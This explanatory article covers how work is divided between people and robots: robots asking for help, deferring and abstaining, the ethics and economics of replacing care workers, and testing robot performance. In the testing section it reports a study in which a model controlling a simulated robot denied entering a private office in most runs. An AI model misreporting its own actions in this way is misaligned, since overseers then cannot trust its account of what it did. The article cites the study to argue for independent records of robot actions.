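# Dividing work between people and robots, and teaching robots when to ask for help

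## What it means for a robot to complement people

Human–robot collaboration is the study of how people and robots share work. It draws on robotics, artificial intelligence, ergonomics and psychology, and covers workplaces from factories to hospitals and private kitchens. Whoever brings a robot into a workplace has to decide which parts of a job to give it and which to leave to people. The robot's builders have to decide what it does when it can't handle something alone, and often it should ask someone for help. Their decision affects how the job is divided, because a robot that asks at the right moments can take on work that would otherwise require a far better machine.

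### Robots and autonomy

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or something similar. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what its sensors pick up. An arm that a person steers from another room does not meet the definition of a robot, so ISO calls it a "robotic device" instead. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both definitions.

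The phrase "without human intervention" is ambiguous, because somebody still has to tell the robot what to do. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency (doing a task without outside help) from self-directedness (choosing one's own goals). A robot can be highly self-sufficient without choosing any of its own goals. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) classifies a robot as fully autonomous even when a person has sent it to fetch food, provided that it performs every action along the way by itself. By that definition, a robot that stops to ask which tray to bring is slightly less autonomous, although it may well be more useful.

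Autonomy means something different for people than for robots. Robotics researchers have mostly treated it as a single scale of how much humans take part in running the machine, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, while philosophers and lawyers discuss it as, among other things, a basic human right. A robot's autonomy can conflict with a person's. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) argues that social robots have strong potential to enhance people's autonomy but can also inhibit or disrespect it in several ways.

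### One job, two arrangements

In a fictional care home, a wheeled robot with one arm, a camera and a microphone fetches the residents' suppers from the kitchen, reheats any that have gone cold and serves them. One evening it runs into trouble three times. First, a care worker tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls of the same size and colour on the counter, and one is metal. Later, a wet plate starts to slip from its gripper. Finally, it brings a tray to a resident's room, and the resident says no.

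A robot complements people when it takes over parts of a job in a way that leaves them with work that matters and makes their contribution worth more. It supplants them when it takes over the whole job, or the parts that mattered, so that the home no longer needs them. The robot's specifications do not determine which happens. The example below splits the care worker's evening into tasks under two managers who have bought the same robot.

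| Task at supper | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying trays | Robot | Robot |
| Heating cold meals | Robot | Robot |
| Helping a resident who cannot manage a spoon | Care worker, with more time for it | A nurse, if the resident rings |
| Noticing that somebody has stopped eating | Care worker | A record of what comes back on the plates |
| Conversation | Care worker | Nobody |
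| Sorting out the robot's problems | Care worker, a few times an evening | A remote operator, paid to watch several homes' robots from a distance |

The robot carries and heats equally well in both homes, but the first manager keeps the care worker on the shift and uses the saved time for the residents, while the second eliminates the care worker's job.

If the home also employed a porter whose whole job was carrying trays, the robot would supplant the porter under either manager, so it only makes sense to talk of a robot complementing a particular person. Nor does the robot complement a care worker who stays on the payroll but spends the evening watching it on a screen, because that worker has lost the parts of the job that mattered. Engineers call deciding who does which task "function allocation."

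### From symbiosis to partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the partnership he foresaw between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very rare situations, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was slight, a record of his own working hours in 1957, and he admitted that one person was a poor sample. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He did not want designers to try to automate everything, fall short, and leave human operators with whatever proved infeasible to automate. In 1951 Paul Fitts had already listed what people and machines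 each do better, and Nehemiah Jordan attacked that way of comparing them in 1963. Licklider expected machines to outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He guessed that the symbiosis would be useful for fifteen years, but added that this "may be 10 or 500".

Licklider wrote about computers that help people think. Around 2001 roboticists took up a similar idea for machines that move. *Robot as partner* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2002) described a way of driving a vehicle remotely in which the robot asks the human driver questions to make up for gaps in its own perception and reasoning. In a symposium paper, Fong and colleagues (2002) wrote that robots should work "not as passive tools, but rather as active partners". In his 2001 keynote *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?*, the design researcher Donald Norman also wanted robots to act like team members, and he warned against automating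 whatever one can and leaving people the rest. A person who only monitors gets bored, loses track of the situation and then has to step in when everything is going wrong at once. He advised either automating a task completely or designing it as a cooperative effort. A robot that asks for help does not automate its task completely, so it has to be cooperative, which means asking early enough that people don't have to watch it constantly. Workers may not want much of a partner, though. The title of a 2026 interview study gives its finding: *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*.

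### How a robot picks its next action

A policy is the rule that determines a robot's next action from what it senses and what people have told it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on robots that explore tunnel-like spaces. One simple policy calls the human operator whenever the robot has moved less than four centimetres for more than twelve seconds. Engineers can also have a computer work out a policy from records of past runs. The learned policy in the same study chooses at each moment between carrying on and asking for help.

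Many policies depend on a probability of success. If the robot's chance of holding on to a wet plate is 0.8, it will drop the plate in about two of ten such attempts. The robot can only estimate this probability, and the estimate can be badly wrong. A low chance of success is also a weak reason to call someone who would do no better. Jiang and colleagues therefore have their system estimate both how well the robot will progress unaided and how much progress is likely if a person steps in. Each estimate is a score from 0 to 1 that measures progress rather than probability. One of the simpler policies in their comparison asks for help only when the first score is below 0.2 and the second is above 0.2.

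Recent robots often plan with a vision-language model, a program trained on large numbers of images and texts that takes in a picture and some words and produces more words. Given a camera image of the kitchen counter and the order about the bowl, it writes steps such as "pick up the plastic bowl" and "open the microwave", which other software turns into arm movements. The model will usually write a plausible plan whether or not it has good grounds for one, and much of the research on asking for help addresses this weakness.

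### Three reasons for needing a person

The robot cannot move the wet plate because its gripper is inadequate, so it needs a person to do something physical, such as drying the plate or carrying it. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University had no arms and had to ask people to press lift buttons for them. A flat battery or an empty fridge can also make a task impossible, and repeating the order more firmly does not help in any of these cases.

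In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are in front of it. The robot could lift either bowl, but it does not know which one the person wants. Ren and colleagues argue that it should ask, since a wrong guess could start a fire. *Introspective Planning* (2024) instead treats the plastic bowl as the only sensible choice, because metal does not belong in a microwave, so the robot can proceed without asking. That reasoning is sound and saves a question, but it is not enough if the resident's soup is in the metal bowl. The robot would then know not to microwave that bowl, but not whether to pour the soup into another bowl, warm it on the stove or heat something else.

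Ordinary speech leaves gaps like these. Licklider observed that people give computers step-by-step instructions but give one another goals and trust the listener to fill in the rest. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three kinds of gap. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous when several apples lie on the table. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because the speaker hasn't said how clean the table must be. A robot told to fetch the toy car from under the table, when it cannot see there, is only uncertain, and it should move and look before asking for help.

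Sometimes a resident refuses a meal that a care worker has told the robot to deliver. The robot can put the tray down, and it can interpret both the order and the refusal correctly, but it shouldn't decide which to follow. That decision is usually the resident's, but if he has just had his insulin, a nurse needs to be told quickly.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it right now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would break any ethical or other norm. The first two apply to the wet plate and the last two to the resident. None applies to the bowls, because the questions are for orders that the robot has already understood. The third question is about timing. A busy robot can usually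 finish one errand and start the next without consulting anybody, and sometimes it should reorder them without being asked. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give the example of a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, and they would not let the thirsty patient overrule it.

It is useful to distinguish these reasons because they call for different helpers, where a helper is anyone who answers the robot. Any passer-by with dry hands can handle the plate, but only the care worker knows which bowl she meant, and the passer-by has no right to decide whether the resident eats. Technical progress will also reduce some of the reasons but not others. Better grippers will handle wet plates, and better models will guess the right bowl more often, but neither gives a robot the authority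 to overrule the resident.

### Asking, deferring, abstaining and handing over

A robot requests help when it asks a person for information, a decision or a physical action before it goes on. For example, it might say "Please dry this plate" and stay in charge of the supper round while it waits. A robot defers when it passes a decision to a person instead of making it, as when it reports the refused supper to the nurse and lets her decide what to do next. Many requests for help are also deferrals, but the one about the plate is not, because it gives no one a decision to make.

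Abstention is withholding an action because the instruction is unclear, impossible or based on a false belief. Examples of such instructions in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* include an order to put a keyboard inside a cup and an order to turn off a monitor that is already off. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) count asking for clarification as a form of abstention. Asking and withholding action often go together, but a robot can leave the monitor alone without asking anything, and it can ask for someone to clear a table while it keeps driving there with the tray.

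Current planners often fail to abstain when they should. Yeke and colleagues gave vision-language models 6,069 instructions, each paired with an image, that a robot should not carry out as given. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for robots, on 16.5 per cent. Better prompting raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6 per cent, so much of the problem was how the model interpreted its task. However, a planner that refused every instruction would score 100 per cent on this set while doing no useful work.

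A robot that abstains from a task may still do it if a person resolves its objection. In work by Briggs and Scheutz, a person ordered a small humanoid robot to walk forward at the edge of a surface. The robot declined because there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked forward.

Handover here means the transfer of control between a robot and a person, though roboticists also use the word for passing an object from hand to hand. If a remote operator takes over the arm to rescue the slipping plate and then returns control, two handovers have taken place. The timing affects other people's work too. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri and colleagues, 2011) plans such transfers as a sequence that can also include changes to what the machine has arranged with the rest of its team. In the care home, that could mean telling the kitchen to hold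 the next tray while the nurse decides. Until she answers, the robot needs a fallback action, such as standing still or putting the tray down.

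## Deciding whether a robot should replace people, assist them or stay out

The first manager in the care home kept the care worker on, while the second used the robot to eliminate her job. Some philosophers and economists think the first manager chose better and that society should push other employers to do the same. Others see little wrong with the second manager's choice beyond the hardship for one worker, and a few look forward to a world where nobody needs a job. A third option is to keep the robot out of some parts of the work, however well it performs.

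### Arguments that depend on what robots can't do yet

A common argument for keeping people in a job is that they still do parts of it better than machines. Darling (2020), in *Will robots take over?*, points out that machines can sort medication around the clock, but her toddler is far better than any robot at understanding context and picking up random objects. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, recalls that he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Software may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job has twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient.

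The argument that robots should assist people instead of replacing them has two premises. The first is that people do some tasks better than robots, and the second is that work goes best when each task goes to whoever does it better. The first premise may stop being true. Darling also called voice assistants disappointing conversationalists, which was fair in 2020 but isn't now. Even while the premise holds, it is a reason to keep people only for the tasks they do better, and those may not add up to a job.

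In *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, Voinea and Wangmo (2025) accept that robots may one day develop empathy and moral capacities, but see no sense in ignoring today's robots to prepare for a future that may never arrive. That is reasonable advice for someone buying a robot this year, but much less useful to a nineteen-year-old deciding whether to train as a care worker.

Even if the robot could do the whole evening's work at least as well as the care worker, three arguments for keeping her would still have some force.

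### Bargaining power

Brynjolfsson's main argument gets stronger as robots improve. It runs roughly like this:

1. People whom production cannot do without can insist on a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions.
2. A machine that does everything a worker does lets the employer do without that worker.
3. People whom employers no longer need depend on whoever controls the machines, even if the state shares out the proceeds for now.
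4. So it is better to build machines that let people do new things than machines that copy what people already do.

He calls getting stuck in that dependence the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. The law professor Frank Pasquale applies similar reasoning to the professions. He told Commonweal that professions at their best give labour power over a sector, so that capital and politicians don't govern it alone.

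Governments could let machines do the work and tax their owners to support everyone else. Brynjolfsson accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would last. He points out that economists once proposed free trade as a bargain in which the winners would compensate the losers, and that the winners reneged once they had gained power. One broken bargain is weak evidence, though. Retired people do no paid work either, and governments find it hard to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population that employers didn't need.

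Brynjolfsson's argument also gives little guidance to a single care home, since keeping one care worker does not strengthen the bargaining power of labour in general. He directs his proposals at governments. A firm with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that an equally profitable firm with no employees does not. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on income from labour but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove this tax incentive to automate without slowing technology down. He prefers broad taxes and training to rules about specific machines, partly because it can be hard to tell in practice whether a machine complements workers or replaces them.

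His other argument is that if Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and free pots but nothing like modern health, because most of the value created since then came from new goods. This objection applies to machines that only copy existing work, but it would not apply to a fully capable robot that could also invent new goods.

### Meaningful work

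In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale (2020) proposes as his first law that robots and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them". He argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves, and that replacing people takes such work away. The law is much broader than it would be if it covered only jobs that are already fulfilling, because it also covers jobs that ought to be. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese care workers earned 965 yen an hour on average in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. By Pasquale's standard, an employer should try to improve a job like this before automating it, whereas many people would consider it a bad job and automate it.

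However, higher pay can also encourage employers to use robots. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compares similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and finds that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent. If care homes respond as factories do, raising care workers' pay gives employers more reason to replace them.

What makes work meaningful is open to debate. In *Robots in the Workplace*, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020) list five aspects: purpose, social relationships, using and developing skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. They conclude that robots can significantly improve or harm each one. Voinea and Wangmo conclude much the same about care work. A robot that lifts residents can free a carer to give emotional support, which many carers value most, but it can also turn her into a machine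 operator.

In his fieldwork in Japanese care homes, James Wright found that staff had to set up, move, clean and oversee the robots. Neither Hug, a lifting robot, nor Paro, a robot seal, replaced a carer, but both reduced the personal contact that was part of the carers' job. Hug reduced physical closeness between carers and residents, and Paro cut into the time they spent together one to one.

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, a paper by researchers at the University of Groningen and Colorado State University, links a doubling of robots in industry to a fall of 0.9 per cent in how meaningful workers found their jobs. The survey data covered 14 industries in 20 European countries from 2005 to 2021, according to TechRadar's *Industrial robots make work less meaningful for real people*. The average effect is small, but some workers could have had large gains and others large losses.

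The philosopher John Danaher rejects the idea that paid work deserves this protection. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers dominate their staff, jobs are insecure, the rewards are unfairly shared and work intrudes on the rest of life. He thinks people can find purpose, skill and friendship in games, families and voluntary projects. If he is right, jobs are only one source of the benefits that the argument from meaningful work is meant to protect, and a society without jobs could provide them in other ways.

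This is a better reply than promising that new jobs will appear, but it assumes a society that already provides everyone with an income. The care worker whom the second manager dismisses loses her wage on Friday and has to look for another job. Brynjolfsson's third premise is also an unanswered problem for the future Danaher describes, because people without paid work would depend on an income that somebody else could stop.

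### Care as a relationship

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that using them in aged care would in practice leave residents with less human contact. Their argument rests on a view of what care is. If good care partly consists in responding to people because they matter to you, and nobody matters to a robot, then a home staffed by robots provides less care even when the robots do every practical task well.

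Carers may lose something too, because looking after someone trains empathy and teaches reciprocity, according to Shannon Vallor, whose work Voinea and Wangmo use. Voinea and Wangmo add that exhausted carers can lose their empathy, so relieving them of some of the work may help. In 2013, Aimee van Wynsberghe compared two kinds of lifting robot. She argued that a machine that a nurse operates preserves more of the care relationship than one that lifts the patient by itself, because the nurse stays in contact with the patient while the machine takes the weight.

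Critics can question the comparison, because the human alternative to the robot is often a rushed stranger or nobody. Some residents would also rather have a machine wash them than a person they hardly know, and it would be odd to overrule them out of concern for them. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, holds that people should be able to decide whether to deal with robots at all, and that anyone who wants only human contact should have that option. Residents have that option only if the home still has enough people on shift, which is a reason to keep staff even if most residents come to like the robot.

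The premise that nobody matters to a robot might also stop being true. In slides from the University of Notre Dame, Howard replies to Pasquale and places Pasquale's view in a long tradition of arguments that machines cannot replace humans. Howard grants that robots will be embedded in society differently from people, but says people also differ from one another in that way. He cares more about which roles people choose to give robots. The argument from care therefore depends partly on what robots are like, unlike the argument from bargaining power. Relatives and friends may also feel free to stay away once a robot covers the practical work, a risk Torras describes that would remain even if the robot cared.

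### The case for replacing people

An employer who can afford a machine that does a dangerous job needs a justification for sending a person instead. The worker's wish to keep the job counts towards that justification but isn't enough by itself. Pasquale accepts this, and would have machines take over dangerous or degrading work provided that the people now doing it get fair pay and a way into other roles. Rajendran (2023), in *We need to discuss what jobs robots should do*, sees no obvious controversy in sending robots to maintain nuclear plants or repair offshore wind farms.

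Care work has its own hazards. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 14.3 per cent of care workers who had left their jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. The case for automating lifting is therefore much stronger than the case for automating serving supper. "Degrading" is harder to apply. Washing a stranger may look degrading to a visitor, but the care worker may consider it the most important part of the day, so it makes sense to ask her.

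The people who receive the service have interests too. Pasquale notes that self-driving cars could prevent many thousands of deaths a year and may also put hundreds of thousands of paid drivers out of work. If both predictions are right, it is hard to see how saving the drivers' jobs could justify the deaths. In the Futures Podcast episode *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, he also acknowledges that many people want the professions automated. A cheaper service can reach people who now get none, and a care home exists more for its residents than for its staff. But residents benefit from savings from automation only if the home spends the money on them or charges them less.

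Keeping somebody in a job for appearances does not help much either. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a law requiring driverless taxis to carry a human attendant. Watching a car drive itself is unlikely to lead to a long career. A worker who can still make decisions and learn on the job is better off, provided the employer hasn't kept her mainly to take the blame for the machine's mistakes.

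These considerations support asking more of an employer who wants to remove a safe job that its holder values than of one who wants to remove only the lifting from a job, but they don't support banning replacement outright. How much more to ask depends partly on what happens to the people who lose their jobs.

### What factory robots did to jobs and wages

The best-known evidence comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). The study divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and estimated how exposed each was to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. Exposure was high where many people worked in industries in which robots were spreading fast. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

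About 3.3 jobs are lost nationally for each robot, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*. MIT Sloan reports a loss of about six jobs per robot within the affected area. The national figure is lower because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods, and estimating that gain requires a model as well as data. These estimates come from comparing places, so they cannot show what happened to any particular worker.

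Jon Chung and Yong Suk Lee used the same framework for 2005 to 2016 and found that the early losses later turned into gains. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16* (2023), a think tank's commentary on their paper, cites this as further evidence that robots do not displace labour on net. Thirteen jobs is a suspiciously large number for one robot to create. Either the effect of robots changed greatly within a few years, or the method picks up other changes in the same places. In both cases, a single figure for jobs per robot is hard to trust.

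Results for individual firms usually look better, but they can mislead. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes a French study in which hours worked rose by 10.9 per cent between 2010 and 2015 at firms that adopted robots. Across the industry, however, a 20-point rise in robot use went with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment. The adopters grew partly at their competitors' expense, so a firm that adopts robots without cutting its own jobs may still cause job losses elsewhere.

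Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed 333,000 people who worked in Dutch industry between 2009 and 2020, using import records to see which firms had bought robots. After a firm adopted robots, wages were about 5.4 per cent lower for workers whose tasks a robot could take over, such as routine manual work, and 3.4 per cent higher for other workers.

Much of that gap arose because firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't directly affect. When the researchers compared each worker's wages with their earlier wages, the loss shrank to 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent. However, wage figures leave out people with no wage, and the directly affected workers were also less likely to stay employed.

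The Dutch results are the most useful of these for deciding about a particular robot, because they show the same purchase complementing some workers and replacing others, as with the care worker and the porter. They don't cover long-term effects on careers. Petrova and colleagues used more than 18 million American résumés to work out where each occupation tends to lead, then added wage data to estimate expected lifetime earnings. One more robot per thousand workers lowered that estimate by about 1.5 per cent, or $3,360. Lower wages explained two-thirds of the fall. The rest came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, and people with 6 to 20 years' experience were affected most. Petrova and colleagues had to infer each area's robot use from its mix of industries, and their study stops in 2016.

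### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

All of those studies concern industrial robots. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, of which 26 per cent had some kind of robot. To estimate the robots' effect on staffing, they used differences between prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise many more robots per home than others. Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a well-run home might be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff. If the subsidy plans affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, staffing differences that follow the subsidies can be attributed to the robots.

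By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and of nurses by 39 per cent. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the growth was among non-regular employees, who have flexible contracts and fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12. The estimates for regular staff were negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

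The survey did not record hours. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have gained a worker without providing more care, and Eggleston and colleagues say that robots may have had no effect on full-time-equivalent staffing. In the simple comparison, total staffing was also only 3 to 8 per cent higher in homes with robots, compared with about 26 per cent using the subsidy method. They suggest that homes struggling to recruit were more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but because the gap between the estimates is so large, it is also important that the subsidies had no other link with staffing. To check this, the researchers compared labour markets in prefectures with and without subsidies and found no notable differences.

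Later surveys by three of the same researchers, in 2020 and 2022, gave similar results. Doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses, according to their summary for the Cato Institute, and homes with more robots used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores. But homes with robots that help residents move about had more falls. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) also reports that care workers' effort shifted towards "human touch" tasks. These are correlations, and they seem to conflict with Wright's observation that robots took up carers' time. Both could be true, since homes differ and a survey of staffing doesn't show what an evening's work is like for a carer.

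Care homes in Japan had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average employer there, and their most common robots in 2017 monitored residents in bed or helped staff to lift them. None of these robots could have served supper to the residents on its own. The evidence suggests that limited robots can complement carers where there are too few of them, but we can learn very little from it about a robot that could do the whole job in a town where people need work.

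### Questions to put to a proposed robot

Before buying the supper robot, the care home's manager could ask the following.

1. What happens without it? If suppers go cold because nobody has applied for the porter's job, the robot fills a vacancy. If the home is fully staffed, it takes somebody's place.
2. Which tasks would the staff gladly give up? The care worker may be happy never to carry another tray but want to go on feeding the resident who cannot manage a spoon. Lifting, which injures people, should go to a machine before either of them.
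3. Who loses, and what will the home do for them? For the porter, Pasquale's condition of fair pay and a way into another role is a sensible minimum, and the manager should settle it before the robot arrives.
4. Where will the saved time go? Unless the manager writes it into the rota as time with residents, charging, cleaning and rescuing the robot may use it up. If the care worker's answers also train the robot, she should know that she may be helping to build her replacement.
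5. Can a resident refuse the robot? The first manager can send the care worker with the tray instead. The second has a remote operator and a nurse on call, so a resident who wants a person at supper may wait a long time.
6. Whose interests does it serve? Arnold and Scheutz (2017), in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a care robot works for the person in front of it, for the provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. A record of uneaten food could help a nurse notice that a resident is ill. A manager could also use it to defend a smaller kitchen budget.
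7. Would the answer change if the robot became much better? The case for letting it carry trays would only get stronger. If the manager wants a person at the table for the residents' sake, a more dexterous robot is no reason to send her home, and it is worth writing that down before the next model comes out.

The second manager's plan does badly on most of these questions. It would be easier to defend in a home that had advertised for months and found nobody, and where the residents would otherwise get no hot supper. Even there, the manager should keep looking for someone to sit with the residents.

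## Measuring what the robot can do compared with people

Whether the care home should let the robot carry suppers also depends on how well it carries them compared with the porter and the care worker. The maker will probably quote a success rate, but the manager still has to test the robot on carrying suppers, because success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that one system, tested in simulated houses, cooked hot dogs in 10 of 10 attempts but bacon in only 2 of 10.

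### Setting up the trials

First, testers have to write down what counts as a delivered supper. For example, the tray must be on the right resident's table within five minutes of leaving the kitchen, with the soup still hot and nothing spilled. The test conditions matter as much as this definition. *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of standard tests that includes 18 tasks for real two-armed robots, fixes the hardware, layout, lighting and the way testers reset the scene so that laboratories can compare results. For a care home, it is more useful to vary the tests by including wheelchairs in the corridor, wet floors, every kind of bowl in the cupboard, and a few orders that the robot ought to refuse.

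RoboCup@Home, a yearly contest for household robots, comes closer to this. Teams get two days to prepare their robots in a model apartment they have never seen, which the organisers stock partly with local groceries. In Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award*, five-time winner Raphael Memmesheimer says the contest appeals because the robot has to enter the arena and manage by itself. Researchers commonly tune a system on a data set and then film it working once, he says.

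Partial credit can make a robot look better than it is. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do household chores, gives points for each part of the goal that the robot achieves. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, which scored 0.615 out of 1 but completed only 41.2 per cent of its attempts. Engineers can learn a lot from partly completed tasks, but a resident waiting for supper isn't helped by a robot that brings the tray to the right room and never reaches the table.

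The testers also need to record the time taken, any damage and each human intervention. In the household contest at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026). If a person intervened, they counted the whole run as remote control and halved its weight in the scoring. That penalty is too light if the home would have to pay someone to stand by, so the manager should also record how long each intervention took.

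The robot's own account of what it did is not a reliable record. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. They designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday use, but it is a good reason to have a person or a separate camera record what the robot does.

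The porter and the care worker should then do the same rounds under the same rules. People spill soup too, so someone should count their spills as well. The care worker should carry the trays by hand, whereas robotics research often uses a different comparison. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that BEHAVIOR's time limit for each task is one and a half times the average for people steering the simulated robot by remote control. Those people took nearly six minutes per task on average. Timing people this way can still help diagnose problems. If a skilled operator cannot carry soup with the robot's arm either, better software alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

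### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot delivers 50 trays without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058. The manager can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the robot fails less than about 6 per cent of the time. In a home that serves 30 suppers an evening, a 6 per cent failure rate would ruin nearly two of them on average.

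If a robot completes every trial without failing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. After 50 trials, the upper limit is about 6 per cent if there were no failures and about 9 per cent if there was one.

Small samples also make it hard to choose between robots. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that the three leading entries in the RoboEval Challenge of November 2026 scored within 0.002 of one another after 50 runs per task. The organisers had to run each entry another 1,000 times per task to separate them, and found success rates of 99.3, 99.1 and 98.9 per cent. A care home can't stage 1,000 test suppers, but someone can walk beside the robot for the first weeks and keep recording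 the results. At 30 suppers an evening, the home would have 300 results in ten days.

Long tasks cause a different problem, because small chances of failure at each step add up. Delivering a supper might take twenty steps, such as opening the microwave, gripping the tray and turning into the corridor. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the delivery, the whole delivery succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. Deliveries to five or six of the 30 residents would fail.

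| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To complete 99 per cent of twenty-step deliveries, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.95 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot can't recover. A robot that detects a missed grip and tries again loses a few seconds instead of the whole delivery. But a step can also succeed in a way that spoils the next one, for instance if the robot lifts the tray at an angle that prevents it from setting the tray down. So the manager should measure whole deliveries, and use the rates for single steps to find where the robot needs help.

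### Results from 2026

On 17 September, the Californian company Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model, which controls a humanoid robot. The robot tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes it had never entered. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to iFeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, but it is probably wider because trials in the same home resemble one another.

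Under the strict scoring rules, the robot got no credit for tidying away twelve toys out of thirteen, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robot had practised these three chores elsewhere, though, so only the homes and the objects were new to it. Most adults would do all three faster and succeed nearly every time. In one video the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to iFeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

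In February, Physical Intelligence, which makes general-purpose models for other firms' robots, reported results from paying businesses. Its model ran a laundry robot autonomously 92 per cent of the time, and another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The 92 per cent measures autonomy, not the share of laundry folded properly. If it refers to working time, somebody has to help for nearly five minutes in every hour. That help costs little if one remote operator can look after a dozen robots, but the robots save very little money if an employee has to stand next to each one.

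In April, Physical Intelligence announced a newer model in *π0.7* (2026). The Decoder reports that a two-armed industrial robot using the model folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time, although nobody had collected folding data for that robot. According to TokenFeed, this matched people's success rate on their first attempts at operating the same unfamiliar robot. That is an impressive result for robot learning, but laundry employees fold shirts with their own hands, so it is weak evidence that the robot could do their job as well as they do.

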